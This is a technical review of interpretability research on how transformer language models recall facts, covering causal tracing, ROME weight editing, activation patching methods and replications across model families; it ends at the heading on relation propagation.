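# Factual recall in language models: mechanisms found with relation templates and facts in natural text

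## Facts, prompt templates and running text

A language model recalls a fact when it produces one that it learned in training and that its input does not state. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, use the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown". GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, continues it with "Seattle". The prompt does not contain that word, so the network must supply it. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, have spent several years trying to find out which parts of the network do this.

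Most of the researchers' experiments use short fixed sentences like the one about the Space Needle. People mostly use language models for conversations, summaries and long answers, where facts come up in passing. Researchers don't yet know whether the mechanisms they found with the fixed sentences also operate in such text.

### One fact in four settings

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object: (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). Knowledge bases such as Wikidata hold facts in this form. Many different texts can express the same triple:

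- A relation template, "The Space Needle is in downtown", which works for other subjects too and stops exactly where the object should come.
- A question, "In which city is the Space Needle?"
- A sentence from a corpus, such as "The Space Needle went up for the 1962 World's Fair and still dominates the Seattle skyline."
- A long answer. Someone asks for a three-day tour of the Pacific Northwest, and in the third paragraph of its reply the model suggests the Space Needle after a morning at a Seattle market.

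The corpus sentence and the long answer are examples of natural context, meaning text not built from a template. Some definitions of recall exclude them. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) defines factual recall as generating the correct object from a prompt that supplies the subject and the relation. A strict reading of this definition excludes the travel plan, because nobody asked for a location.

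### From the prompt to the next word

A model of the GPT type works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2). The sprinter Pietro Mennea becomes four tokens: "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL. Each layer computes two updates and adds them to the vector. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write this for token $i$ at layer $\ell$ as

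$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the update from attention and $m$ the update from the MLP. Because the layers only add, the vector at each position is a running total, and researchers call it the residual stream.

Each attention layer has several heads. For each position, a head assigns weights to that position and earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of their transformed vectors. A mask sets the weights on all later positions to zero. Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small two-layer network that works on each position separately. Several researchers interpret it as a memory in which the first weight matrix matches a pattern and the second writes the associated content. Claims about where models store facts rely heavily on this interpretation.

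After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. This process is called next-word prediction. To generate a long answer, the model selects a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

The logit lens applies the final matrix to vectors from lower layers, which gives a ranked list of words for each vector. Geva and colleagues found "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark" among the top words for the last token of "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. They caution that the lens only approximates what a vector encodes, especially in early layers. A word's absence from an early layer's list is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

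### The prompt sets

Much of the field relies on four overlapping collections. The oldest is LAMA, which Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). They counted a model as knowing a fact if it could fill the object into a sentence with a blank. For the Wikidata relations, they wrote one template per relation by hand, like "[S] was born in [O]". Other parts of LAMA come from a common-sense database and from 305 rewritten quiz-style questions. They kept only objects of a single token, because generating several tokens brings in extra settings, such as beam size and length normalization, that would obscure the knowledge they wanted to measure. They acknowledged that a different template sometimes does better, so they treated their scores as a lower bound on what a model knows.

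BERT, the best-known model tested with LAMA, can fill a blank anywhere in a sentence, but left-to-right models cannot. *Knowledge-Aware Language Model Pretraining* (2020) notes that for such models LAMA keeps only the statements whose missing word comes last. The familiar recall prompt, with the object as the next word, comes from this technical limit.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, used several wordings per relation instead of one. Their collection, ParaRel, has 328 patterns for 38 relations. They took LAMA's templates, added correct automatic paraphrases, searched Wikipedia for further wordings and wrote more themselves. A consistent model should name the same channel after "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on". BERT-large gave matching answers for about 61% of such pairs, even though it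 could choose only among objects that fit the relation. BERT-large is an old model, and its score doesn't tell us how consistent current models are, but the result showed early on that a correct answer to one wording does not guarantee a correct answer to another.

CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built on ParaRel, serves to test model editing: changing a model so that it states a different object for a given fact. It has 21,919 records. The one for Gazi University contains:

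- the prompt "The headquarters of {} is in", with the true object, Ankara, and a false replacement, Glasgow;
- two paraphrases of the prompt;
- ten neighborhood prompts about other bodies with headquarters in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent, whose answers an edit should leave alone;
- ten generation prompts, which repeat three wordings and approach the fact indirectly, for instance "One can get to Gazi University's headquarters by navigating".

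The record comes with Wikipedia articles about things that really are in Glasgow, for comparison with the text that the edited model writes. CounterFact therefore includes some free text, but only for evaluating edits.

Meng and colleagues built Known1000 for causal tracing, which damages the subject in a prompt and then restores internal states one at a time. They needed facts that GPT-2 XL gets right, so they let the model continue CounterFact templates and kept the texts in which the correct object appeared before any other capitalized word. Then they cut each text just before the object and sampled 1,000 of them. The average probability of the right token was 27.0%, so the model was, on average, quite uncertain about these "known" facts. Geva and colleagues similarly used only CounterFact prompts that the model completes correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J, which has 6 billion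 parameters.

Prompts of this kind have experimental advantages. With a one-token answer, the experimenter can compare a single probability before and after an intervention. If the data mark the subject, the experimenter knows which positions to damage or block. And if every prompt has the same parts, results can be averaged over a thousand prompts. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, sort all tokens into six bins, among them the last subject token and the last token of the prompt. A thousand travel plans would be hard to align in this way. Models can also be probed with naturally occurring text, but *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing* (2024) observes that most earlier work used templates, and that in biomedicine the predictions correlated strongly with the template.

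### Four ways in which running text differs

Word order determines what information is available when the model processes the subject. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", "Needle" comes before any word about location, and the causal mask blocks attention to later tokens. What the MLPs add at that position therefore can't depend on whether the sentence continues with the tower's height, its architect or its city. In "The city that is home to the Space Needle is", the token "Needle" can attend to "city", so the network could in principle retrieve Seattle at that position. CounterFact contains both orders. For example, its record for Gazi University includes "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" and "Gazi University is headquartered in". An average over the dataset may therefore combine two different processes.

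There is modest evidence on how much the order of subject and relation in a prompt matters. *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024) compares prompts like "Given France, the capital of this one is" with prompts like "Tell me that the capital of France is". In both, the relation affected the last position at earlier layers than the subject did, but the gap was much less clear when the relation came first in the sentence. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) treats the words before the subject as a separate category when tracing facts in GPT-2 XL, with prompts like "The mother tongue language of Isabelle Breitman is". *Relation Before Entity* (2026) also finds that relation information controls the last position before subject information does, by 10 to 16 of the layers it tests. This is an order across layers, separate from the order of words in the sentence. All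 of these experiments used controlled prompts.

Running text also names its subjects less neatly. A travel writer might refer to the Space Needle as "the flying-saucer tower from the 1962 World's Fair". The token "Needle" is absent, so the network must identify the tower before it can supply a city. Even in proper names, the last subject token is not always the decisive one. In examples from Meng and colleagues, the decisive word in "Windows Media Player" is "Windows", and the location of "Mitsubishi Electric" does not depend on "Electric".

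The surrounding text also affects factual recall. Given "My sister moved to Seattle, so we went up the Space Needle, which is in downtown", a model can copy "Seattle" from the first clause without recalling where the Space Needle is. Other contexts make the fact harder to recall. In *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026) replace the question about the capital of Germany with a short story in which Alex arrives in Germany and heads for the country's political capital, then ask which city Alex goes to. Accuracy generally fell across nine models and five languages. Preceding text also changes the model's internal state at the subject, so Meng and colleagues average the vector that represents a subject in an edit over several short random openings.

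The last difference is that a template tests for one token at a fixed position. Even then, a model could truthfully continue "The Space Needle is in" with "Washington", "the Pacific Northwest" or "downtown Seattle", and the last two begin with a word that doesn't name a place. Some objects span several tokens, and Geva and colleagues accept "Wash" as the answer when the model is generating "Washington". If the prompt is only "Tell me about the Space Needle", the city may appear in the second sentence of the reply, the fifth, or never. The experimenter can't tell from the prompt which position to examine, and the network may have selected Seattle well before the word appears.

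### Three questions that often merge

A model's outputs are enough to show whether it still gives a fact in a new setting. In an early test with natural text, Petroni and colleagues took up to 100 facts per relation and blanked out the object in ten Wikipedia sentences for each fact. On average, BERT ranked the right word near the top, and its rankings varied less from sentence to sentence than those of most other models tested, though it may well have seen those sentences in training.

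A model may use different components to produce the same fact in a template and in running text, because different mechanisms can produce the same word. Saynova and colleagues give the example of "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model may complete with "Sweden" because it has learned where Lindgren was born or because her name sounds Swedish. To tell these mechanisms apart, a researcher has to intervene on the network in both settings and compare the results. The components may also differ between models. On subject-relation prompts, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* finds that early MLPs play the largest role in GPT-style models, while attention does in models based on Alibaba's Qwen family.

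Causal tracing alone does not show that those components store the fact. It works on activations, the temporary values of a single run, whereas storage is a claim about weights, which stay fixed after training. A state can be vital to an answer only because it passes on what other weights supplied. Geva and colleagues also distinguish causal tracing, which tests where critical information is located during the run, from their own method of blocking attention, which tests where that information travels.

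Researchers hold three main views on these questions. Meng and colleagues propose a single localized mechanism, in which middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token recall its properties and attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. Saynova and colleagues argue that the mechanism depends on the prompt, because correct completions mix exact recall with name-based shortcuts, guesses and ordinary language modelling, and each produces different results when analysed with the same tools. The third view is that tracing does not show where a fact is stored. Its main support is a 2023 result by Hase and colleagues, who found that an edit can change a fact even when it is made in a different part of the network from where localization methods place the fact. Geva and colleagues cite this result as a motive for their own work.

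## The case for one localized mechanism: causal tracing and ROME

The claim that language models recall facts through one localized mechanism goes back to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Meng and colleagues hypothesized that MLPs in the middle layers store facts and recall them at the subject's last token. In their account, the outputs of these MLPs add up from layer to layer, and attention in higher layers then copies the sum to the end of the prompt.

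Meng and colleagues also conjecture that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. They base this on an earlier finding that swapping the order of transformer layers changes a model's behaviour very little. If they are right, it does not matter which middle layer stores a particular fact.

The evidence for one localized mechanism comes from two kinds of intervention. Causal tracing changes activations during a run to find which ones affect the answer. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) changes the weights of a single MLP to test whether this rewrites a fact.

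### Three runs on the same prompt

Causal tracing compares three runs of the model on one prompt, for example "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt as it stands, and the experimenter saves the state $x_i^{\ell}$ at every token $i$ and layer $\ell$.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of all the subject's tokens. Embeddings are the vectors that enter the first layer. The words "is in downtown" stay intact, but the model has lost much of the information about which subject they refer to, and it usually gets the city wrong.
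3. In the restored run, the noise stays in place, but the experimenter overwrites one state with its saved clean value. The model computes everything after that point in the normal way.

Let $o$ be the correct object, $P[o]$ its probability in the clean run and $P_*[o]$ its probability in the corrupted run. The total effect measures how much damage the noise does:

$$\text{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o]$$

The indirect effect of a state measures how much of the damage its restoration repairs:

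$$\text{IE}(x_i^{\ell}) = P_{*,\,\text{clean } x_i^{\ell}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

As an example with invented probabilities, suppose the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.60 in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 0.50. Restoring the state at "Needle" in layer 15 raises the probability to 0.35, so the indirect effect of that state is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25, half of the total. Restoring the state at "in" in the same layer raises it only to 0.12, an indirect effect of 0.02. The experimenter would conclude that the state at "Needle" carries much of the information the model uses to produce "Seattle", and that the state at "in" carries almost none.

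Restoring the last position after the last layer always returns the full 0.60, because the output depends only on that state, so a large effect there is uninformative. Indirect effects also don't add up to the total effect. In the invented example, restoring "Needle" at layer 16 might also give 0.35, because the state at layer 16 contains most of what was already present at layer 15. The two effects of 0.25 would then overlap almost completely, so it would be wrong to conclude that each layer holds half of the fact.

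### Results for a thousand facts

Meng and colleagues ran this procedure on GPT-2 XL with the 1,000 prompts of Known1000. They drew the noise from a normal distribution whose standard deviation was three times that of the model's token embeddings, and repeated each prompt with ten noise samples. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the correct token from 27.0% to 8.47%. They report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

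They then restored three kinds of state: the full vector at one position and layer, the outputs of MLPs alone, and the outputs of attention alone. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten MLP or ten attention layers at once, from four below the layer they name to five above it. The MLP peak "at layer 17" therefore comes from restoring layers 13 to 22, about a fifth of the network.

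| Restored | Position | Centre of the peak | Average indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full state | Last subject token | Layer 15 | 8.7 points |
| Ten MLP outputs | Last subject token | Layer 17 | 6.6 points |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | not stated | 1.6 points |
| Ten attention outputs | Final token of the prompt | Layer 32 | about 8.0 points |

The last value follows from the paper's average score of 16.5% for this restoration. The paper gives no number for MLPs at the final token, but says that attention is more important there. The figure for the full state is uncertain, because an appendix gives an average score of 15.0% for the same peak, which would make the effect about 6.5 points.

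The early site, at the last subject token, is no stronger than the late site at the end of the prompt. The late site must exist because the model predicts the answer from the final position. Nothing in the setup guarantees the early site, so Meng and colleagues consider it the more important result. Their new finding was that restoring a few states in the middle of the network, several words before the answer, can recover nearly half of the lost probability.

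Averages hide differences between facts. Choosing the best group of ten MLP layers separately for each prompt raised the score to 23.6% on average, close to the clean value, while using the best single location for the whole set raised it only to 15.0%. Part of this gap arises because choosing a maximum for each prompt also selects favourable noise, but part of it arises because the decisive position differs between facts. For the place where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive word was "Madame". In another prompt, no part of the subject's name was decisive, and the model's answer that the person played the piano seemed to be a guess based on the word "performing". So even on template prompts, the proposed mechanism is a typical pattern with exceptions.

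Meng and colleagues ran a further experiment to show that the MLPs at the early site compute something rather than merely pass information on. Restoring a state also changes all later computation at the same token, including the later MLPs. They therefore restored the state again while freezing the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, whereas states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention in the same way produced no such transition. This fits a process in which low layers represent the name, MLPs in the middle layers add stored information about the person or thing named, and higher layers no longer depend on the MLPs at that position.

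They also checked whether the early site was an artifact of how they added noise. The last subject token was also the last token with noise, which might have made it look special, so they added noise to the following token as well. The effects shrank somewhat but remained concentrated at the last subject token. The strength of the noise mattered more. With a third of the usual standard deviation, the corrupted run differed so little from the clean run that there was hardly any effect to trace. Noise that matched the mean and covariance of real embeddings gave smaller total effects than the standard noise, but they were large enough for tracing. All these alternatives still feed the network random vectors that don't correspond to any real name.

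### The ROME edit

Tracing measures activations, so Meng and colleagues used a separate test of whether the MLP's weights store the association. They wrote a false fact, such as (Space Needle, located in, Paris), into one MLP and checked whether the model then behaved as if it had learned the fact.

The first of the MLP's two weight matrices expands the input into a longer vector, and a nonlinear function turns that vector into $k$. The second matrix, $W$, maps $k$ to the MLP's output, $Wk$. ROME treats $W$ as an associative memory, an idea from the early 1970s. On this view, training has stored many pairs of a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ in $W$, so that $Wk_i \approx v_i$ for each pair. If the keys are the columns of a matrix $K$ and the values are the columns of a matrix $V$, then $WK \approx V$.

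The edit adds one more pair $(k_*, v_*)$, where $k_*$ represents the Space Needle and $v_*$ leads the model to predict "Paris". It should return the new value exactly and disturb the old pairs as little as possible. This is a least-squares problem with a constraint:

$$\text{minimize } \|\hat{W}K - V\| \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

The solution assumes that the old matrix was already the best fit to the old pairs, which means that

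$$WKK^T = VK^T$$

Adding the constraint with a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$, and setting the derivative to zero, gives a similar equation for the new matrix:

$$\hat{W}KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes $V$. This is convenient, because nobody has a list of the values that training stored. With $C = KK^T$, which is symmetric and assumed to be invertible, what remains is

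$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T$$

The constraint $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ then fixes $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The numerator is the difference between the desired output for the Space Needle and the MLP's current output. The edit is called "rank-one" because it changes $W$ by a column vector times a row vector. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda\,(k_*^T C^{-1} k)$. If the factor in parentheses is close to zero, the output barely changes. A key for a similar tower may give a larger factor, so the edit may also change the output for that tower.

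The key comes from running the model. The experimenter reads the vector $k$ inside the chosen MLP at the last subject token, and this is where the result of causal tracing enters the method. The key is the average of this vector over $N$ short prefixes $u_j$, each followed by the subject $s$:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(u_j + s)$$

Finding the value takes a search. Gradient descent looks for a vector $z$ which, in place of the MLP's output at the last subject token, makes the model predict the new object $o^*$ after the prompt $p$. With $P_z$ for the predictions of the model with this replacement, the search minimizes

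$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z[o^* \mid u_j + p] \;+\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_z[\cdot \mid p'] \,\|\, P[\cdot \mid p']\big)$$

The first term rewards predicting the new object. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, here the model's distributions over continuations of a second prompt $p'$, such as "Space Needle is a", with and without the replacement. Without this term, the search could find a vector that yields "Paris" but also makes the model describe the Space Needle as something other than a tower. The key represents only the subject, so the relation affects the edit only through the value. That single value has to support everything that the MLP contributes about the Space Needle.

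In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues edited layer 18, the centre of the MLP effects in their traces. On 7,500 CounterFact records, the edited model gave the new object a higher probability than the old one on 100.0% of the original prompts and 96.4% of the paraphrases. On prompts about neighbouring subjects, it gave the correct object the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one MLP layer reached 87.9% on paraphrases but only 40.4% on neighbours. Of the tokens and layers they tested, ROME worked best at the last subject token, and its effect on paraphrases peaked at layer 18. They conclude that they understand both where and how the model stores facts.

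One experiment fine-tuned the attention weights at layer 33, near the centre of the late site, to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then completed the original prompt with "Rome", but when asked what the Eiffel Tower is, it still described a symbol of France. ROME's edit did carry over to such questions. This difference supports the idea that late attention chooses words while middle MLPs supply knowledge, but the comparison is weaker because the two edits also differ in method.

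The agreement between traces and edits is the strongest argument for the hypothesis, since the two methods intervene on different things. But a successful edit is limited evidence about storage, because writing an association into a matrix doesn't prove that training put the original one there. The derivation of ROME's update works for any linear map, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the update to several linear maps in Mamba, an architecture without a transformer's attention layers. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) note that ROME's default layer in GPT-J, layer 6, also follows from averaged traces. They also find that edits succeed at layers that tracing does not single out, which is the main challenge to using tracing to choose where to edit.

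Meng and colleagues also note that ROME's edits work in only one direction. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. A writer can state the fact either way, so the association that Meng and colleagues locate is narrower than the fact triple.

### Where ordinary text enters the method

ROME uses ordinary text only to estimate the matrix $C$. Meng and colleagues ran articles from a May 2020 copy of Wikipedia through the model and collected 100,000 key vectors. They sampled from all tokens, including function words and punctuation, not just names. $C$ therefore describes which directions in key space are common when the model processes encyclopedic prose. The formula uses the inverse of $C$ to steer the edit away from those directions, so that the edit disturbs the processing of other text less.

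The prefixes are a weaker kind of running text, because the model generates them itself and they are unrelated to the subject. The main description of ROME mentions 50 prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, but the appendix on implementation gives 20, half of them 5 tokens long and half 10. The appendix reports that ROME's overall score, which combines success on original prompts, paraphrases and neighbours, was 86.1 without the prefixes and 89.2 with them. A little preceding text thus makes the key somewhat more reliable. More text adds almost nothing on this benchmark, since adding ten prefixes of 50 tokens raised the score only to 89.3.

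Neither the Wikipedia articles nor the prefixes test the mechanism on natural text. Both are part of the edit, not of causal tracing. The articles supply background statistics about keys, and Meng and colleagues did not run causal tracing on sentences in them that state facts. The prefixes come before a prompt that still names the subject in full and ends where the object belongs. They test whether an edit tolerates a few unrelated words before the subject, which is very different from a paragraph that has already discussed the subject. The tracing prompts contain some text that GPT-2 XL wrote, but each starts from a template and asks for one fact.

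### Noise or another real subject

The most direct objection to the traces is that a network never encounters noisy embeddings in training, so its behaviour in the corrupted run may reveal little about how it works normally. Activation patching is the general name for methods that copy an internal state from one run into another, and causal tracing is the version that corrupts the input with noise. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much the results depend on using noise.

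As an alternative, Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject with another real one. The clean prompt might be "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" (Paris) and the corrupted one "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of" (Kyoto). They then copied a state from the clean run into the corrupted run and measured how far the prediction moved towards Paris. They assembled 145 such pairs from CounterFact and Known1000. The two prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens and different answers, and each serves once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. GPT-2 XL gave the correct token an average probability of 49.0% on these prompts, higher than on the prompts that Meng and colleagues traced.

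They patched the MLP outputs at the last subject token, five layers at a time. They reproduced the clear peak around layer 16 when they corrupted the subject with noise, but the peak was no longer salient when they swapped in another real subject. Across the window sizes they tried, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with the swap. They found this difference with both the probability of the right answer and the logit difference, which is the pre-softmax score of the right answer minus that of the other subject's answer.

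The claim about the subject's last token held up better than the claim about a narrow range of MLP layers, at least when effects are measured by probability. Zhang and Nanda added up the MLP effects over all layers and compared the last subject token with the middle tokens of the subject. In terms of probability, the last token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle ones after a swap and 1.74 times with noise, so the swap made the last token stand out more even though it flattened the peak across layers. In terms of logit difference, the ratios were 1.22 and 0.77, so the last token had little or no advantage.

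Restoring many layers at once also makes the peak more pronounced. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, patching a group of layers together produced a peak 1.40 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of patching them one by one. Single layers showed only a weak peak. Several MLPs may jointly do what none of them does alone, as expected under the hypothesis that their outputs accumulate, or a block of clean layers may keep corrupted information out. The peak alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

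Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the network's normal operation, but their evidence comes from a task other than factual recall. In sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", certain attention heads in GPT-2 small attend to the name that should come next. On clean prompts, these heads gave that name an average attention weight of 0.58. With noise added, they split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Swapping names instead of adding noise preserved the heads' normal pattern, with the roles of the names reversed. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and it may not apply to factual recall.

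The peak may also be weaker because the swapped subjects share information. The Eiffel Tower and Kinkakuji Temple are both famous landmarks in cities, so whatever the MLPs compute for both of them is already present in the corrupted run, and restoring it changes nothing. Noise removes this shared information as well. If so, both results are correct, but the swap measures what distinguishes one landmark from another, while noise measures almost everything that the name contributes.

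Zhang and Nanda do not call the results with noise illusory, and on some arithmetic problems they found a sharper peak with the swap than with noise. They recommend swapping in real tokens wherever possible, and using noise only when no analogous subject exists or the tokens can't be aligned. They prefer logit difference to probability, partly because a probability near zero cannot fall much further and so hides components that work against the right answer. They also advise patching single layers first and treating any result from a group of layers as a joint effect.

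This advice is hard to follow with natural text. The recommended method needs a second text in which a different subject fits, has the same number of tokens and leads to a different answer at the same position. Such pairs are easy to build from templates. But in a paragraph about the Space Needle, swapping in the Eiffel Tower would contradict most of the surrounding sentences, and the corrupted text would again be unlike the text the model normally processes. Noise is easier to apply there, as long as the experimenter finds every mention of the subject, but how to interpret its results is less certain.

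### The early site in other models

Meng and colleagues repeated their traces on GPT-2 Medium and Large, GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. They found the early site in all of them, with MLPs playing a large part, although the effect peaked in different layers. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first layers also mattered at the last subject token. Meng and colleagues suggested that attention weights might help to store facts in these models, or that the models might have to gather the parts of a name into its last token within a layer or two because they have fewer layers than GPT-2 XL.

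The same ambiguity affects *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, in which Choe, Cho and colleagues traced 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The DeepSeek models are LLaMA and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further, so they don't add an independent architecture. For each model, Choe and colleagues took 100 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly and added noise to the subject. Their first evidence for the claim that Qwen relies more on attention comes from restoring activations at the last subject token. Early MLPs had large effects in most GPT and LLaMA models, while in Qwen models and the DeepSeek models based on them, early attention had large effects too.

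Their severing experiment suggests the opposite. As in the earlier work on GPT-2 XL, they restored a state and then held one type of component at its corrupted values. They did this at the layer where that type's effects were most concentrated, and measured how much the average indirect effect fell.

| Model | Fall when the MLP is severed | Fall when attention is severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
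| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84% | about 0% |

By this test, the Qwen model depends on its MLPs about as much as the LLaMA model does. Choe and colleagues argue that the method underestimates attention, because information can take another route when one attention layer is severed. They therefore zeroed the updates from five consecutive layers at the last subject token and counted how many of the model's 50 top-ranked words fitted the subject, judging fit by comparing the words with Wikipedia passages about it. Blocking early attention sharply reduced the count in most Qwen models, but it also did so in LLaMA-3.2-3B, so the effect does not fully separate the two families.

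This third experiment shows that early attention matters in Qwen, but not that it stores the facts. If early attention gathers the tokens of a name, blocking it would leave the MLPs without a recognizable subject, and the related words would disappear even if the MLPs held all the knowledge. The measure also covers anything associated with a subject, not only the object a prompt requests. Together, the severing results and this possible role for attention make it more likely that the early MLP site recurs in Qwen, and that early attention contributes more to it there than in most GPT and LLaMA models.

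*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) supports this with a separate set of traces. Masked diffusion models start with a fully masked answer and fill it in over several steps, rather than writing from left to right. Every position can attend to every other, so "Needle" can attend to "is in downtown" and to the empty answer slot. This removes the causal mask, which might have explained the early site.

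Park and Jo traced two such models, LLaDA and Dream, alongside left-to-right models of matching size and depth, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. To make the models comparable, they divided each indirect effect by the total effect for the same fact. All four models had an early site at the last subject token, where MLPs had the larger effect, and a late site where attention did. In Qwen and Dream, early attention also contributed, but Park and Jo still identify the MLPs as the primary site in both. Dream's similarity to Qwen is weak evidence of a general rule, since Dream's developers started from Qwen's weights. LLaDA's early site is stronger evidence because its developers trained the model from scratch.

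The peaks in the diffusion models were lower and more spread out. This difference remained when Park and Jo compared facts to which both models of a pair gave similar probabilities, so lower confidence does not fully explain it. They conclude that recall happens in the same place in both kinds of model but is spread more widely in the diffusion models. Blocking MLPs pointed to the same early-to-middle layers. Edits also worked best at the last subject token, though the best layers for editing only partly overlapped with those identified by tracing.

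These replications make it unlikely that the early site is peculiar to GPT-2 XL or to left-to-right training. But they all corrupt the subject with noise, so they leave the same uncertainty about how sharp the peak is. They also test different networks on the same kind of text. Choe and colleagues give their models only a subject and a relation from CounterFact. Park and Jo also take their facts from CounterFact, where the target objects for their edits are almost always a single token (20,442 of 20,877 with LLaDA's vocabulary). LLaDA and GPT-2 XL differ in size, training objective and attention pattern, but both received short prompts that name the subject, state one relation and leave only the object to fill in.

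## How attention is said to read the answer from the subject

Causal tracing finds important states at the subject's last token and, in later layers, at the end of the prompt. It doesn't show how the answer gets from one position to the other, or why the model produces "Seattle" and not something else it associates with the Space Needle. Geva and colleagues propose an account with three steps:

1. Subject enrichment: early MLPs add many attributes of the subject to the state at its last token.
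2. Relation propagation: attention carries information about the relation to the last position of the prompt.
3. Attribute extraction: attention in higher layers uses the relation to pick out one attribute from the subject's state and moves it to the last position.

They tested each step on CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL and GPT-J complete correctly.

### Subject enrichment

Geva and colleagues apply the logit lens to the state at the last subject token and take the 50 top-ranked tokens, $T$. They compare these with a set $A_s$ of candidate attributes for the subject $s$. The attributes rate is the share of the 50 that appear in the set:

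$$\text{attributes rate} = \frac{|T \cap A_s|}{|T|}$$

The candidates come from Wikipedia. For each subject, Geva and colleagues retrieve 100 paragraphs with BM25, a standard method for ranking texts by keywords, and keep those that contain the subject's exact name in the text or title. This filter removes, for example, paragraphs about the 2004 Games from the results for the 2020 Summer Olympics. They split the remaining paragraphs into tokens and discard duplicates, common words and tokens shorter than three characters. For GPT-2 XL, this leaves an average of 1,154 candidates per subject.

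In both models, the attributes rate at the last subject token rises through the layers to nearly 50%. In the middle and upper layers, this rate is far higher than at the subject's first token, the token after the subject or the end of the prompt. The input embeddings explain only part of this. In GPT-2 XL, the best embedding among a subject's tokens averages 19.3%, and the mean of the subject's embeddings has a rate of 4.1%.

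To find out which components add the attributes, Geva and colleagues zeroed the updates at the last subject token for ten consecutive layers. Removing early MLP updates lowered the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL by about 88%, while removing attention updates lowered it by less than 30%. This is good evidence that enrichment depends on the early MLPs, but weaker evidence that these MLPs store the attributes, as with early attention in Qwen.

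The attributes rate also measures association more than knowledge. The top words for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". But exact matching misses synonyms, so *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* replaces it with a measure of similar meaning.

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, read the subject's state by copying it into a different prompt, such as "The capital of X is", at the position of X, and letting the model continue. On twelve factual and common-sense tasks, this method clearly outperformed trained classifiers on six and roughly matched them on five. So an attribute can be recovered from the state without the original prompt. But as Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out, the layers that run after the copy can add information, so the state may not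 have contained the whole answer.

Two other papers complicate the view that a single token gathers everything about the subject. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the last token's state does not, in general, contain the entire name. Recovering "Mandelbrot" from its final token, "t", is much harder than recovering "France", which is one token. The state could still hold the subject's attributes even if it loses the spelling of the name. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) traces the paths by which individual facts enter the subject's state and finds no single compact route. If that is right, removing ten adjacent layers is too coarse a test to show where any one fact enters.

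### Relation propagation

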